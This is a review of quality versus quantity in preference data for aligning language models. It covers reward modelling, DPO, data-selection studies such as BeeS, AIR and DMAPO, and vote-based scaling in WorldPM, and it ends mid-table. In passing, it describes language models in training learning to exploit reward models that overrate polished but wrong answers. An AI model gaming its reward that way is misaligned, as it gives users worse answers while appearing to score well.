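# Quality versus quantity in preference data for aligning language models

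## How models learn from preference data, and what quality and quantity mean

Preference data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response someone judged better. Developers train large language models on these pairs because most people can say which of two answers they prefer more easily than they can write an ideal answer or define one by a rule. This training comes late in a model's development, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example responses.

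Comparisons cost money, so a developer with a fixed budget can check a small set closely, gather as many pairs as possible, or label only the pairs that seem most worth it. People call this choice quality versus quantity, but each word has several meanings, so two experiments can seem to disagree when they have measured different things.

### From prompt to label

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected the dataset now known as Anthropic-HH. A crowdworker typed a request into a chat window, received two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. In a second version of the task, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the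 two.

Suppose a worker asks how to get candle wax out of a carpet. One response explains how to lift it with a warm iron and a paper towel, and the other suggests calling a cleaner. The worker picks the first, which gives a pair made up of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Anthropic's workers also marked how strongly they preferred the chosen response. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally in training.

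### From label to trained model

The usual way to train on such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out its steps and propose a shortcut. Both routes rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one response to the other:

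$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the iron scores 1.5 and the cleaner 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that 73% of people will choose the iron. A difference of 0.2 gives 55%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction. Bai and colleagues tested the formula on choices they had held back from training. It fitted very well for a model trained on helpfulness data alone, and slightly less well for one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data.

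Nobody observes the hidden scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is normally a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Its loss on a single pair, which training averages over the dataset and tries to make small, is

$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. At a margin of 1 the loss is 0.31; at a margin of −1, where the reward model ranks the pair the wrong way round, it is 1.31. The push that a pair exerts on the margin equals the probability that the reward model currently gives to the rejected response, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. It follows that a wrong label on an easy pair does more than waste the pair. It pushes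 hard in the wrong direction.

The language model then writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to reach

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\ \|\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model it started from. The first term is the average score over prompts from the dataset $D$. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved from the frozen copy's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty matters because the reward model has only learned to score responses like those in its training pairs, and its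 scores may mean little for responses that are very different.

The shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the best solution to the RLHF objective takes the frozen model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, this expresses the score through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so that term cancels, and the loss on one pair becomes

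$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the trained model's probability of writing response $y$ divided by the frozen model's. If the trained model has become twice as likely to recommend the iron and half as likely to recommend the cleaner, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the margin is only 0.14. This gives a predicted preference of 53%, so training continues to increase the margin. DPO learns only from the responses in the dataset, whereas in RLHF the reward model scores text that no annotator has read.

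By 2026, developers were using these methods in the last stages of training alongside rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. NVIDIA's October report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes using both together to train the larger of two open models, with each response sent to either a checker or a reward model. NVIDIA then trained specialist "teacher" models and distilled them into one. The alignment teacher learned mainly through RLHF, on a blend that included newly collected preference data, and it received 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second. The reward model also provides AI feedback, since it is a language model that reasons about the responses before scoring them, but it still depends on human comparisons. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained such a model on human comparison sets and a synthetic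 safety blend. Other developers buy no new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026) relies on an open reward model that Liu, Zeng and colleagues had presented in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using automatic checks alone, because every prompt in the corpus allowed one. Open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, so comparisons are still useful there.

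### How experimenters measure improvement

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so many experiments on preference data use best-of-N instead. As Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *WorldPM*, the language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the one with the highest score becomes the output. If a new dataset yields a better reward model, the selected responses should improve, and researchers can test this without retraining the language model.

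The usual measure is the win rate, the share of test prompts on which one model's response beats another's. A win rate means little unless the reader knows the opponent. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compared its best-of-N responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared models trained on cleaned data with models trained on the same data uncleaned, and reported a "win-tie rate", which counts ties in favour of the cleaned side.

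Results also depend on who compares the responses. Most recent work uses an LLM judge, a language model that reads both responses and picks the better one. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gave the same response pairs to four such judges and a small group of non-experts. By majority vote, the judges gave the trained model 63.3% wins and 13.3% losses, while the people gave it 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses, with many more ties. The trained model scores higher with the judges if only wins count, higher with the people if ties are added to wins, and about the same with both (83% and 85%) if ties are excluded. Part of the gap between human and LLM verdicts here therefore comes from how ties are handled, which matters when a paper reports only one of these rates.

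Some experiments replace human annotators with a model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced a setup in which a "gold-standard" reward model supplies the labels. The experimenter trains smaller reward models on those labels, optimizes against them, and checks the result with the gold model's scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label data for reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. This setup gives experimenters control because labels are cheap and the right answer is always known. But the gold model defines what counts as right, and its preferences may be more consistent than those of a group of people. These results show how models learn from a simulated annotator, and they need separate support before anyone applies them to human data.

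### Four things called quality

Most people who talk about the quality of preference data mean correct labels. The noise rate is the share of pairs whose label disagrees with a reference standard, so it depends on the standard chosen. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement of 76% on summaries and 73% on general instructions from earlier projects. These figures amount to disagreement of 24 to 37%, which is within the 20 to 40% that researchers commonly quote as the noise rate, though two careful people can disagree without either being wrong.

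A preference pair can be labeled correctly even when both responses are bad. Anthropic collected its harmlessness data by having workers steer each conversation toward the more harmful reply, so the later comparisons were often between two poor responses. Bai and colleagues came to think that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. Poor chosen responses also harm the model directly in pipelines such as Yeh and Li's, where it first learns to imitate them during SFT.

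The contrast between the two responses in a pair also matters, because a model learns little about what people want from near-identical responses, whatever the label. Shen and colleagues measured contrast by comparing numerical representations of the two texts, and found far more near-duplicates in Anthropic-HH than in UltraFeedback. This is because Anthropic drew its responses from one family of models, while Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback by sampling four models for each prompt from a pool of 17. Selecting for high-quality responses can reduce contrast. When Bai and colleagues kept only the pairs in which both responses scored highly, their reward model's accuracy fell. Two excellent answers are hard for models to tell apart, and presumably for annotators too.

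Coverage, finally, is a property of the whole dataset and can't be judged from single pairs. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, hired annotators in the United States who had no expertise in programming, so they removed prompts that contained code or were not in English. This made sense for label quality, but it left the dataset with no direct examples of questions in Spanish or bugs in Python. A dataset also needs to cover a range of annotators. At one stage about 20 crowdworkers had produced some 80% of Anthropic's data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the preferences behind such data as "noisy and potentially heterogeneous", and a single Bradley–Terry score has trouble distinguishing noise from real disagreement. If half the annotators like short answers and the other half like long ones, the estimated difference between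 short and long answers shrinks toward zero, just as it would if everyone had labelled at random.

Yeh and Li's definition of a low-quality pair includes poor prompts, poor responses and unreliable labels, but not contrast or coverage. A cleaning method could therefore remove every pair that fits the definition and still leave a dataset lopsided.

### Three ways to count

The size of a dataset usually means its number of pairs, which can be a poor guide to how many situations the data cover. UltraFeedback has 340,025 pairs but only 63,967 distinct prompts, because almost every prompt has four responses, which can form up to six pairs. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) likewise draws 166,800 preference records from 44,600 prompts. Pairs that share a prompt still add information, but they add less coverage than the number of pairs suggests.

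The number of labels per pair is a separate quantity, and increasing it improves label quality. Suppose each annotator is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Then 30,000 judgments could label 30,000 pairs once each with 75% accuracy, or 10,000 pairs three times each, with the majority vote right about 84% of the time. Real annotators share blind spots, such as favoring a confident tone or a long answer, so their mistakes are not independent and the true gain is probably smaller.

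Five datasets recur in the research:

| Dataset | Described by | Size | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | Bai and colleagues | about 162,000 pairs: 118,000 on helpfulness, 44,000 on harmlessness | crowdworkers |
| UltraFeedback | Cui and colleagues | 63,967 prompts, 340,025 pairs | GPT-4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Ji and colleagues | 44,600 prompts, 166,800 preference records | a team of more than 28 people, jointly with AI |
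| HelpSteer2 | Wang and colleagues | 10,681 prompts, one pair each | about 1,000 people, on average 3.41 per response |
| SynPref-40M | Liu and colleagues | 40 million pairs, 26 million after curation | people for a small verified part, language models and reward models for the rest |

Some of these pairs come from comparing the ratings of two responses rather than from a direct choice between them. GPT-4 scored each UltraFeedback response from 1 to 5 on four aspects, and HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response on five, including helpfulness and verbosity.

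The largest set in the table has almost four thousand times as many pairs as the smallest, but the difference in the work needed to make them is much less obvious. The HelpSteer2 team kept three ratings for each response and excluded about half of all the annotations it had paid for. On a rough count, people read and rated about six pairs' worth of text for every pair in the final set, or some 64,000 readings. Anthropic-HH has fifteen times as many pairs as HelpSteer2 but took only about two and a half times as many readings, at least 162,000. Even that comparison is loose, because HelpSteer2's annotators had more to rate each time, while Anthropic's workers had to write the prompts.

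Comparing 10,000 careful pairs with 10,000 careless ones therefore favours quality, because it leaves out the cost of the extra care. Adding 100,000 cheap pairs to a small set and reporting a gain favours quantity, unless the experiment also tests spending the same money on improving the existing pairs. A fair experiment would measure which change improves the model more at equal cost. Bai and colleagues framed their own decision in terms of return on investment. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return as a smaller set with heavier checking, but they did not run the comparison.

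## The case for a small, carefully chosen dataset

People who favour a small dataset argue that a model has already learned most of what it needs before preference training begins. On this view, it can already write both good and bad answers to most requests, and preference training only changes how often it writes each kind. If that is right, a few thousand clear comparisons should be enough, and a doubtful comparison is worse than none because it may train the model to write bad answers more often.

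### From imitation to preferences

The best-known version of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which formats to use when interacting with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts with example responses. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves.

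Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated its response as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, in 65%. In a smaller experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Enlarging the filtered set up to 16-fold made no difference to the grade.

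However, LIMA learned by imitation from data that contained no preference pairs, so it can't show how many pairs a model needs. GPT-4 still won 57% of its comparisons with LIMA, and these results don't show how much of that lead came from RLHF.

Later work has supported part of the hypothesis. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models from three open families on growing sets of examples. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but accuracy in maths, coding and multi-step questions kept rising, roughly as a power of the number of examples. They also trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths copy 46.5%, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answers on 84.4% of the problems.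 This complicates the case for small datasets, because much of the evidence for small preference sets comes from LLM judges.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defend the hypothesis by making it precise. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a target score:

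$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\ \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ a program with access to those weights. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available. With the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3, a 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised accuracy on the same maths test from under 30% to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and longer programs added little.

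The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that the last few points on a task may take far more information, and one smaller model's accuracy kept rising until about 6 gigabytes. On both accounts, a model makes most of its gains early and then improves slowly. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds a reason to doubt the word "superficial", because post-training changed weights in the models' early layers and affected how well they judged a text, which is more than adjusting the format of their output.

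None of this work measured preference pairs. It makes a small preference set most plausible for improving tone, format or general helpfulness, and least plausible for improving reasoning. The idea of using a small, carefully chosen dataset has still spread to preference data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes LIMA as a motivation for selecting data, but reports that random selection was hard to beat when it tried selecting data during training.

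### Selecting from an existing dataset

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, offer a mathematical reason why noisy pairs do harm. They assume that each label reflects the true margin between two responses plus a random error. Suppose the true margin is 2, so that people should prefer the better response 88% of the time, and the error is equally likely to be +2 or −2. The labels then reflect a margin of 4 or 0, so they favor the better response 98% or 50% of the time, or 74% on average. A reward model fitted to these labels learns a margin of about 1.05, roughly half the true one. Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage.

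Keeping only the pairs with large measured margins has the opposite effect. The model learns margins that are too large, because these pairs rarely have reversed labels and their measurement errors tend to favour the chosen response. The two biases can offset each other, but not necessarily exactly. In the example, shrinkage also leaves the ranking of the two responses unchanged, so it better explains why a model trained on noisy pairs might learn too little than why it might get worse.

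Their selection method, BeeS, estimates each pair's margin in two ways. An existing reward model supplies the external margin. For the implicit margin, the researchers train a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs, and measure how far this training has shifted its probabilities toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. They need both because the two margins are only weakly correlated. They convert each margin into a rough probability that the label is right, counting any margin of −2 or below as zero, and combine the two:

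$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Training uses the top-ranked pairs, and a pair needs support from both sources to rank near the top. Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.1 combine to only 0.5.

In their first test, Deng and colleagues kept 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets, or 2 to 3% of the total, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. The table shows win rates as judged by GPT-4.

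| Training data | Reddit summaries | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random pairs | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| 2,000 by external margin | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| 2,000 by implicit margin | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| 2,000 by BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

BeeS was the only selection method that did well on all three. On the Reddit summaries, however, even a random set of about a fiftieth of the pairs beat the full dataset. Every run made two passes over its data, so the full Reddit run involved about 46 times as many updates as the small ones. The full dataset may therefore have done worse because of too much training rather than bad pairs.

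The second test is more convincing on this point. Deng and colleagues kept 6,000 pairs, a tenth of UltraFeedback, and trained two versions of Llama-3 8B. They repeated this with a variant of the dataset in which Llama had written the responses. In all four cases, the full dataset beat 6,000 random pairs, and the 6,000 pairs chosen by BeeS beat the full dataset. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions with GPT-4 as judge, BeeS's raw win rates were about 4 points higher than the full dataset's. After a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, the gains ranged from 1.4 to 4.1 points. For other models, the corrected gain was 8 points with Mistral-7B but only 0.2 with Qwen-2.5-14B. Deng and colleagues didn't repeat their runs, and with 805 prompts, chance alone can easily move a win rate by a point or two, so the smallest gains are weak evidence.

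### Improving the pairs without adding any

BeeS ranks pairs that already exist, so it doesn't show which step of making a dataset matters most. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the steps one at a time in *AIR*. They took prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and gathered eight responses to each, four from the model they would train and four from other models. Llama-3.1-70B then scored the responses from 0 to 9. The model they trained was an 8-billion-parameter Llama that had already been through SFT, and they always used DPO.

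The simplest annotation instructions worked best. Asking the scoring model to give a single score to one response at a time produced better results than showing it two responses together, and adding detailed guidelines to the paired version made the results even worse. The best prompts were those whose responses received similar scores, which He and colleagues take as a sign that the prompt brings out fine distinctions.

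He et al. found that three things helped when choosing response pairs: a gap of 2 or 3 points between the scores, a chosen response that scored at least 8, and pairing a response from the model itself with one from another model. In these mixed pairs, it mattered that the chosen response didn't always come from the same source. When the chosen responses all came from other models and the rejected ones all came from the model itself, the average on three benchmarks dropped from 29.4 to 15.9. They think that training then suppressed the model's own way of writing in general.

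They then added these changes one after another, with 14,000 pairs each time:

| Training data | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 34.0 |
| Ordinary pairs | 40.4 |
| + responses scored one at a time | 42.2 |
| + moderate score gap | 42.6 |
| + high-scoring chosen response | 44.0 |
| + own and other models' responses mixed | 44.6 |
| + prompts with similar scores | 45.7 |

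The improvement over ordinary pairs is 5.3 points, nearly as much as the 6.3 points that ordinary preference training added to the SFT model, and it required no extra pairs. But about 85% of it comes from the three benchmarks that LLM judges score. On the two that rely mainly on checkable answers, the gains were 1.6 and 2.3 points. This fits the earlier finding about LIMA, that a small set changes the style of answers more easily than their accuracy.

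AIR shows that better pairs help, but every version had 14,000 pairs, so it doesn't show that 14,000 are enough, and He and colleagues expect the gains to grow with more data. Their results also seem to conflict with BeeS. They found that pairs with a margin of 4 points or more did worst, while BeeS selects the pairs with the largest margins. The two groups measured margins on different scales, so this may not be a real contradiction, but it does show that researchers who favor careful selection can disagree about which pairs to select.

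### Filtering the model's own responses

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, filter much more strictly and start from responses instead of ready-made pairs. Their method, DMAPO, begins with 13,559 prompts from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Mistral-7B, the model they want to improve, writes four responses to each prompt, for a total of 54,236 candidates. Three copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, score every candidate from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth copy checks for flaws in the reasoning and can take up to 0.15 points off all three scores.

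A response counts as desirable if its scores for helpfulness, accuracy and conciseness are all at least 7, and as undesirable if they are all at most 4. In both cases, the variance of the three scores must be below 2.5. The filter discards everything else. For example, it discarded a response promising that intermittent fasting would cure diabetes and raise IQ, which scored 6 for helpfulness, 3 for accuracy and 7 for conciseness.

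The filter kept 1,871 responses (3.45%), 951 desirable and 920 undesirable. Because these are single responses rather than pairs, Yao and colleagues trained with KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each response. They say the method works within what the model can already do and adds no new knowledge, which is the basic small-data position.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4o grades out of 10, the trained model scored 7.50. A model trained on 1,871 random candidates scored 7.10, and one trained on all 54,236 scored 7.05. Mistral-7B scored 7.41 before any of this training, and six of the seven standard methods that Yao and colleagues tried, with 10,000 to 60,000 examples each, lowered its score. DMAPO's advantage on this benchmark therefore comes mostly from avoiding that decline.

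Other measures show a clearer benefit. On IFEval, where a program checks whether the response follows instructions such as a word limit, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 57.3%. With GPT-4o as judge, the DMAPO model beat a model trained on 10,000 pairs with SimPO, another relative of DPO, on 50.4% of 129 new prompts and lost on 27.1%. The results were almost the same with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge. But the maths score on MT-Bench fell from 6.45 to 5.70, and when Yao and colleagues repeated the procedure with Llama-3.1 8B, the model ended slightly below its starting point, at 7.80 compared with 7.85.

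Without the flaw-finding step, the filter kept 2,043 responses and the MT-Bench score was only 7.24. But when Yao and colleagues replaced the evaluators with Llama-3.1-70B, the score hardly changed (7.45), even though the new selection overlapped with the old by only 71%. It isn't obvious why a net 172 extra responses should matter more than replacing over a quarter of the set. The advantage also appears only near the chosen threshold. Looser filtering that kept 2,712 responses gave 7.25, and stricter filtering that kept 542 gave 7.18, which at least shows that a set can be too small.

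### The quantity hidden in the selection

The main objection is that each small set was selected from a much larger one. Deng and colleagues needed about 60,000 labelled pairs to find their best 6,000. They also needed a reward model from the series described in *Skywork-Reward*. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained that series on 80,000 preference pairs, which were themselves selected from larger collections. Liu and colleagues trained the successors to those models on 26 million pairs.

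Building a small dataset can take many more judgments than the dataset contains. AIR's 14,000 pairs came from a pool of about 270,000 scored responses, and the scoring model belonged to a family whose developers, as He and colleagues point out, used far larger preference datasets. DMAPO's evaluators made over 200,000 separate assessments, and its whole procedure took 13.8 GPU-hours, compared with 2 for ordinary DPO on 10,000 existing pairs. Even for LIMA, Zhou and colleagues chose Stack Exchange answers partly by how many votes they had received.

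How much this matters depends on what each study compared its small set with:

| Study | Small set | Same-size comparison | Full-pool comparison | Training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 2,000 or 6,000 pairs | random pairs | yes | two passes each, so 10 to 46 times as many updates on the full pool |
| He and colleagues | 14,000 pairs | ordinary pairs | no | equal |
| Yao and colleagues | 1,871 responses | random responses | yes | one pass each, so 29 times as many updates on the full pool |

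Defenders of small datasets can point to the same-size comparisons. With equal numbers of updates, chosen data beat random or ordinary data in all three studies, so the content of the set clearly matters. They can also argue that in two of the studies the larger pool was already available and needed no further labeling, yet using all of it made the model worse. This second argument is weaker because Deng and colleagues and Yao and colleagues fixed the number of passes, which gave the larger sets more updates. A fair test would find the best training length for each set separately.

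Selection also need not be expensive. Building a reward model costs a lot, but reusing one costs little, and anyone can download the one that Deng and colleagues used. Their selected pairs worked with three other training methods, and their procedure worked for models from the Mistral and Qwen families. A developer who already has a large pool of data and a good scorer can select pairs at almost no extra cost, and the evidence suggests that selection usually helps. DMAPO is less economical because each new model has to generate its own responses.

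A developer who has neither is in a different position. On Anthropic-HH, choosing pairs by the external reward model alone did no better than choosing at random. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the preferences the reward model had learned and those in the dataset. Someone collecting preferences in a new language or a specialist field would face the same problem, and might have to gather a lot of data before they could tell which part to keep.

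## The case for more preference data

People who want more data expect preference learning to scale the way pretraining does. In pretraining, a model's loss falls roughly as a power law in the amount of text, so each doubling of the data cuts the loss by about the same fraction, or about 7% if the exponent is 0.1. If preference comparisons work the same way, a developer who keeps collecting them can expect steady gains and has no obvious reason to stop at a few thousand.

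On this view, wrong labels also matter less, because random mistakes average out. Suppose people prefer answers with a worked example 70% of the time, and a quarter of all labels are wrong at random. The recorded share in favour drops to 60%. With only 25 pairs, most labels would favour answers without one about 15% of the time, but with 2,500 pairs this would almost never happen. The argument doesn't cover blind spots that annotators share, because there more labels only reinforce the wrong rule.

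If having more labels can make up for noise in them, the labels don't have to come from paid annotators. Millions of people already vote on answers in public forums. Their votes are a crude signal, but they cost the developer almost nothing.

### Early evidence

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning on human comparisons. They used 5.8 million pairs of StackExchange answers with different vote scores, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, and 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism, treating the restored text as the better version. They then fine-tuned the models on small datasets about summaries, everyday reasoning and ethics.

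With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage of training on votes clearly raised accuracy in models above about a billion parameters, but not in smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs it helped less. The stage helped consistently only if the models also learned to imitate the better text in each pair. When they learned only from the comparisons, it eventually did more harm than good. Askell and colleagues suspect that comparisons alone teach trivial features such as length. They didn't study how the benefit changes with the number of votes, so their work is better evidence for using cheap data than for using more of it.

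Bai and colleagues found that, on their helpfulness data, a reward model's accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the dataset doubled. The gain was roughly one percentage point per doubling, if the logarithm in their formula is the natural one. Comparisons between summaries gave a different pattern, and the researchers couldn't find a simple rule for it.

Meta then bought human labels on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 1,418,091 comparisons, collected in weekly batches. Larger reward models were more accurate. Accuracy also rose with more data and was still rising when Meta had used all of it, and Meta took this as a sign that more annotation would help. But Meta also kept switching to the newest version of its chat model to generate the responses, so the amount of data alone may not explain the rise.

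More data could also help only so much on some pairs. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs in which they had marked one response "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of the pairs in which they found the difference negligible or were unsure. Meta kept over a million StackExchange pairs and several other public datasets in its preference data because they did no visible harm and might stop the chat model from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

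### Fifteen million pairs from votes

*WorldPM*, published in May 2025 by researchers at Alibaba and Fudan University, is the largest public test of the position. Wang and colleagues treated each StackExchange question as a prompt and scored every reply by its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one if the asker accepted it. They then randomly drew two replies with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as chosen. For instance, when someone asked whether a planet that doesn't rotate could have gravity, a short reply with four votes was labelled as chosen and a long, rambling one with none as rejected. Most questions have only one reply and so give no pair, but the rest gave about 15 million pairs.

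Wang et al. trained separate models on pairs of replies with gaps of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and at least 11 votes. The four models' average scores over five benchmarks were between 70.3 and 71.3, so pairs with small gaps were about as useful as pairs with large ones. This weakens the case for selecting pairs by margin, although a gap in votes partly reflects how many people saw the question.

For the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass over the data, then measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets from outside the forums. Lower loss is better, and a model that gives every pair even odds has a loss of 0.69.

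| Type of test | What the model must do | How the loss changed with more pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | reject a well-written response that contains an error or misses the question | fell as a power law at all three sizes |
| Objective (6 sets) | pick the correct response in coding, maths, knowledge or instruction following | no progress at 1.5B; weak progress on two sets and rising loss on harder ones at 7B; fell on all six at 72B |
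| Subjective (3 sets) | match the choices of Chatbot Arena users, HelpSteer2 annotators or GPT-4 | no downward trend at any size |

The adversarial result is the strongest evidence for collecting more preference data. Reward models often give high scores to polished but wrong answers, and a language model in training can learn to exploit this. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weakness may come partly from too little training data. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, since Aouad and colleagues found that a square-root-logarithmic law fitted well when a simulated annotator supplied the labels.

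On the objective tests, the value of more data depends on the size of the model. A developer with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model would have gained nothing on these tests from 15 million pairs. Using a larger model does not always solve the problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that reward models that output a single score, as these do, improved only marginally when scaled to 70 billion parameters, while models that write out their judgment improved a lot between 7 and 32 billion.

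### Why the subjective tests stayed flat

Wang and colleagues think the main reason is style. Early in training, their model was right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer reply, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about level, while the second rose slowly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. The model relied on length at first and gradually learned to judge by other things. If the judges behind a test set like long, heavily formatted answers, a model that stops rewarding length will score worse on it.

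To check this, Wang et al. corrected the scores for length and for formatting such as lists, headers and bold text. After the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the human test sets, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's choices. But the loss didn't fall as the number of pairs grew, which they leave as an open question. The correction also made little difference on HelpSteer2, where trained annotators had followed detailed guidelines, so length and formatting can't explain the lack of progress there. Perhaps the voters on StackExchange want something different from the people who labelled these test sets.

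Best-of-N results were similarly mixed. Wang and colleagues had their models pick the best of 256 responses, then had two LLM judges evaluate the picks. On AlpacaEval, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after only 0.6 million pairs, whereas on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, results kept improving up to 10 million. The amount of data that seemed useful differed by a factor of about 17 between two benchmarks that are both meant to measure general helpfulness. Arena Hard's judge is told to value concise answers, while AlpacaEval's is asked only for the best one "from a human perspective".

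The flat curves for subjective tasks probably matter more in practice than the falling ones, because developers still depend on comparisons for open-ended requests. Wang and colleagues largely accept this. They conclude that progress on subjective tasks will depend more on better annotation and better preference modelling than on more votes.

### Votes in place of human labels

The votes were more useful as a starting point. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, starting from either plain Qwen2.5 or a version already trained on the votes. They describe all three datasets as human preference data, although GPT-4 labelled one of them, UltraFeedback. The table shows their average results for the 72-billion-parameter model after correction for style, first from plain Qwen2.5 and then from the vote-trained version.

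| Type of test | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 80.2 → 81.4 | 80.9 → 81.7 | 82.0 → 82.6 |
| Objective | 69.7 → 74.9 | 72.2 → 75.5 | 78.1 → 79.0 |
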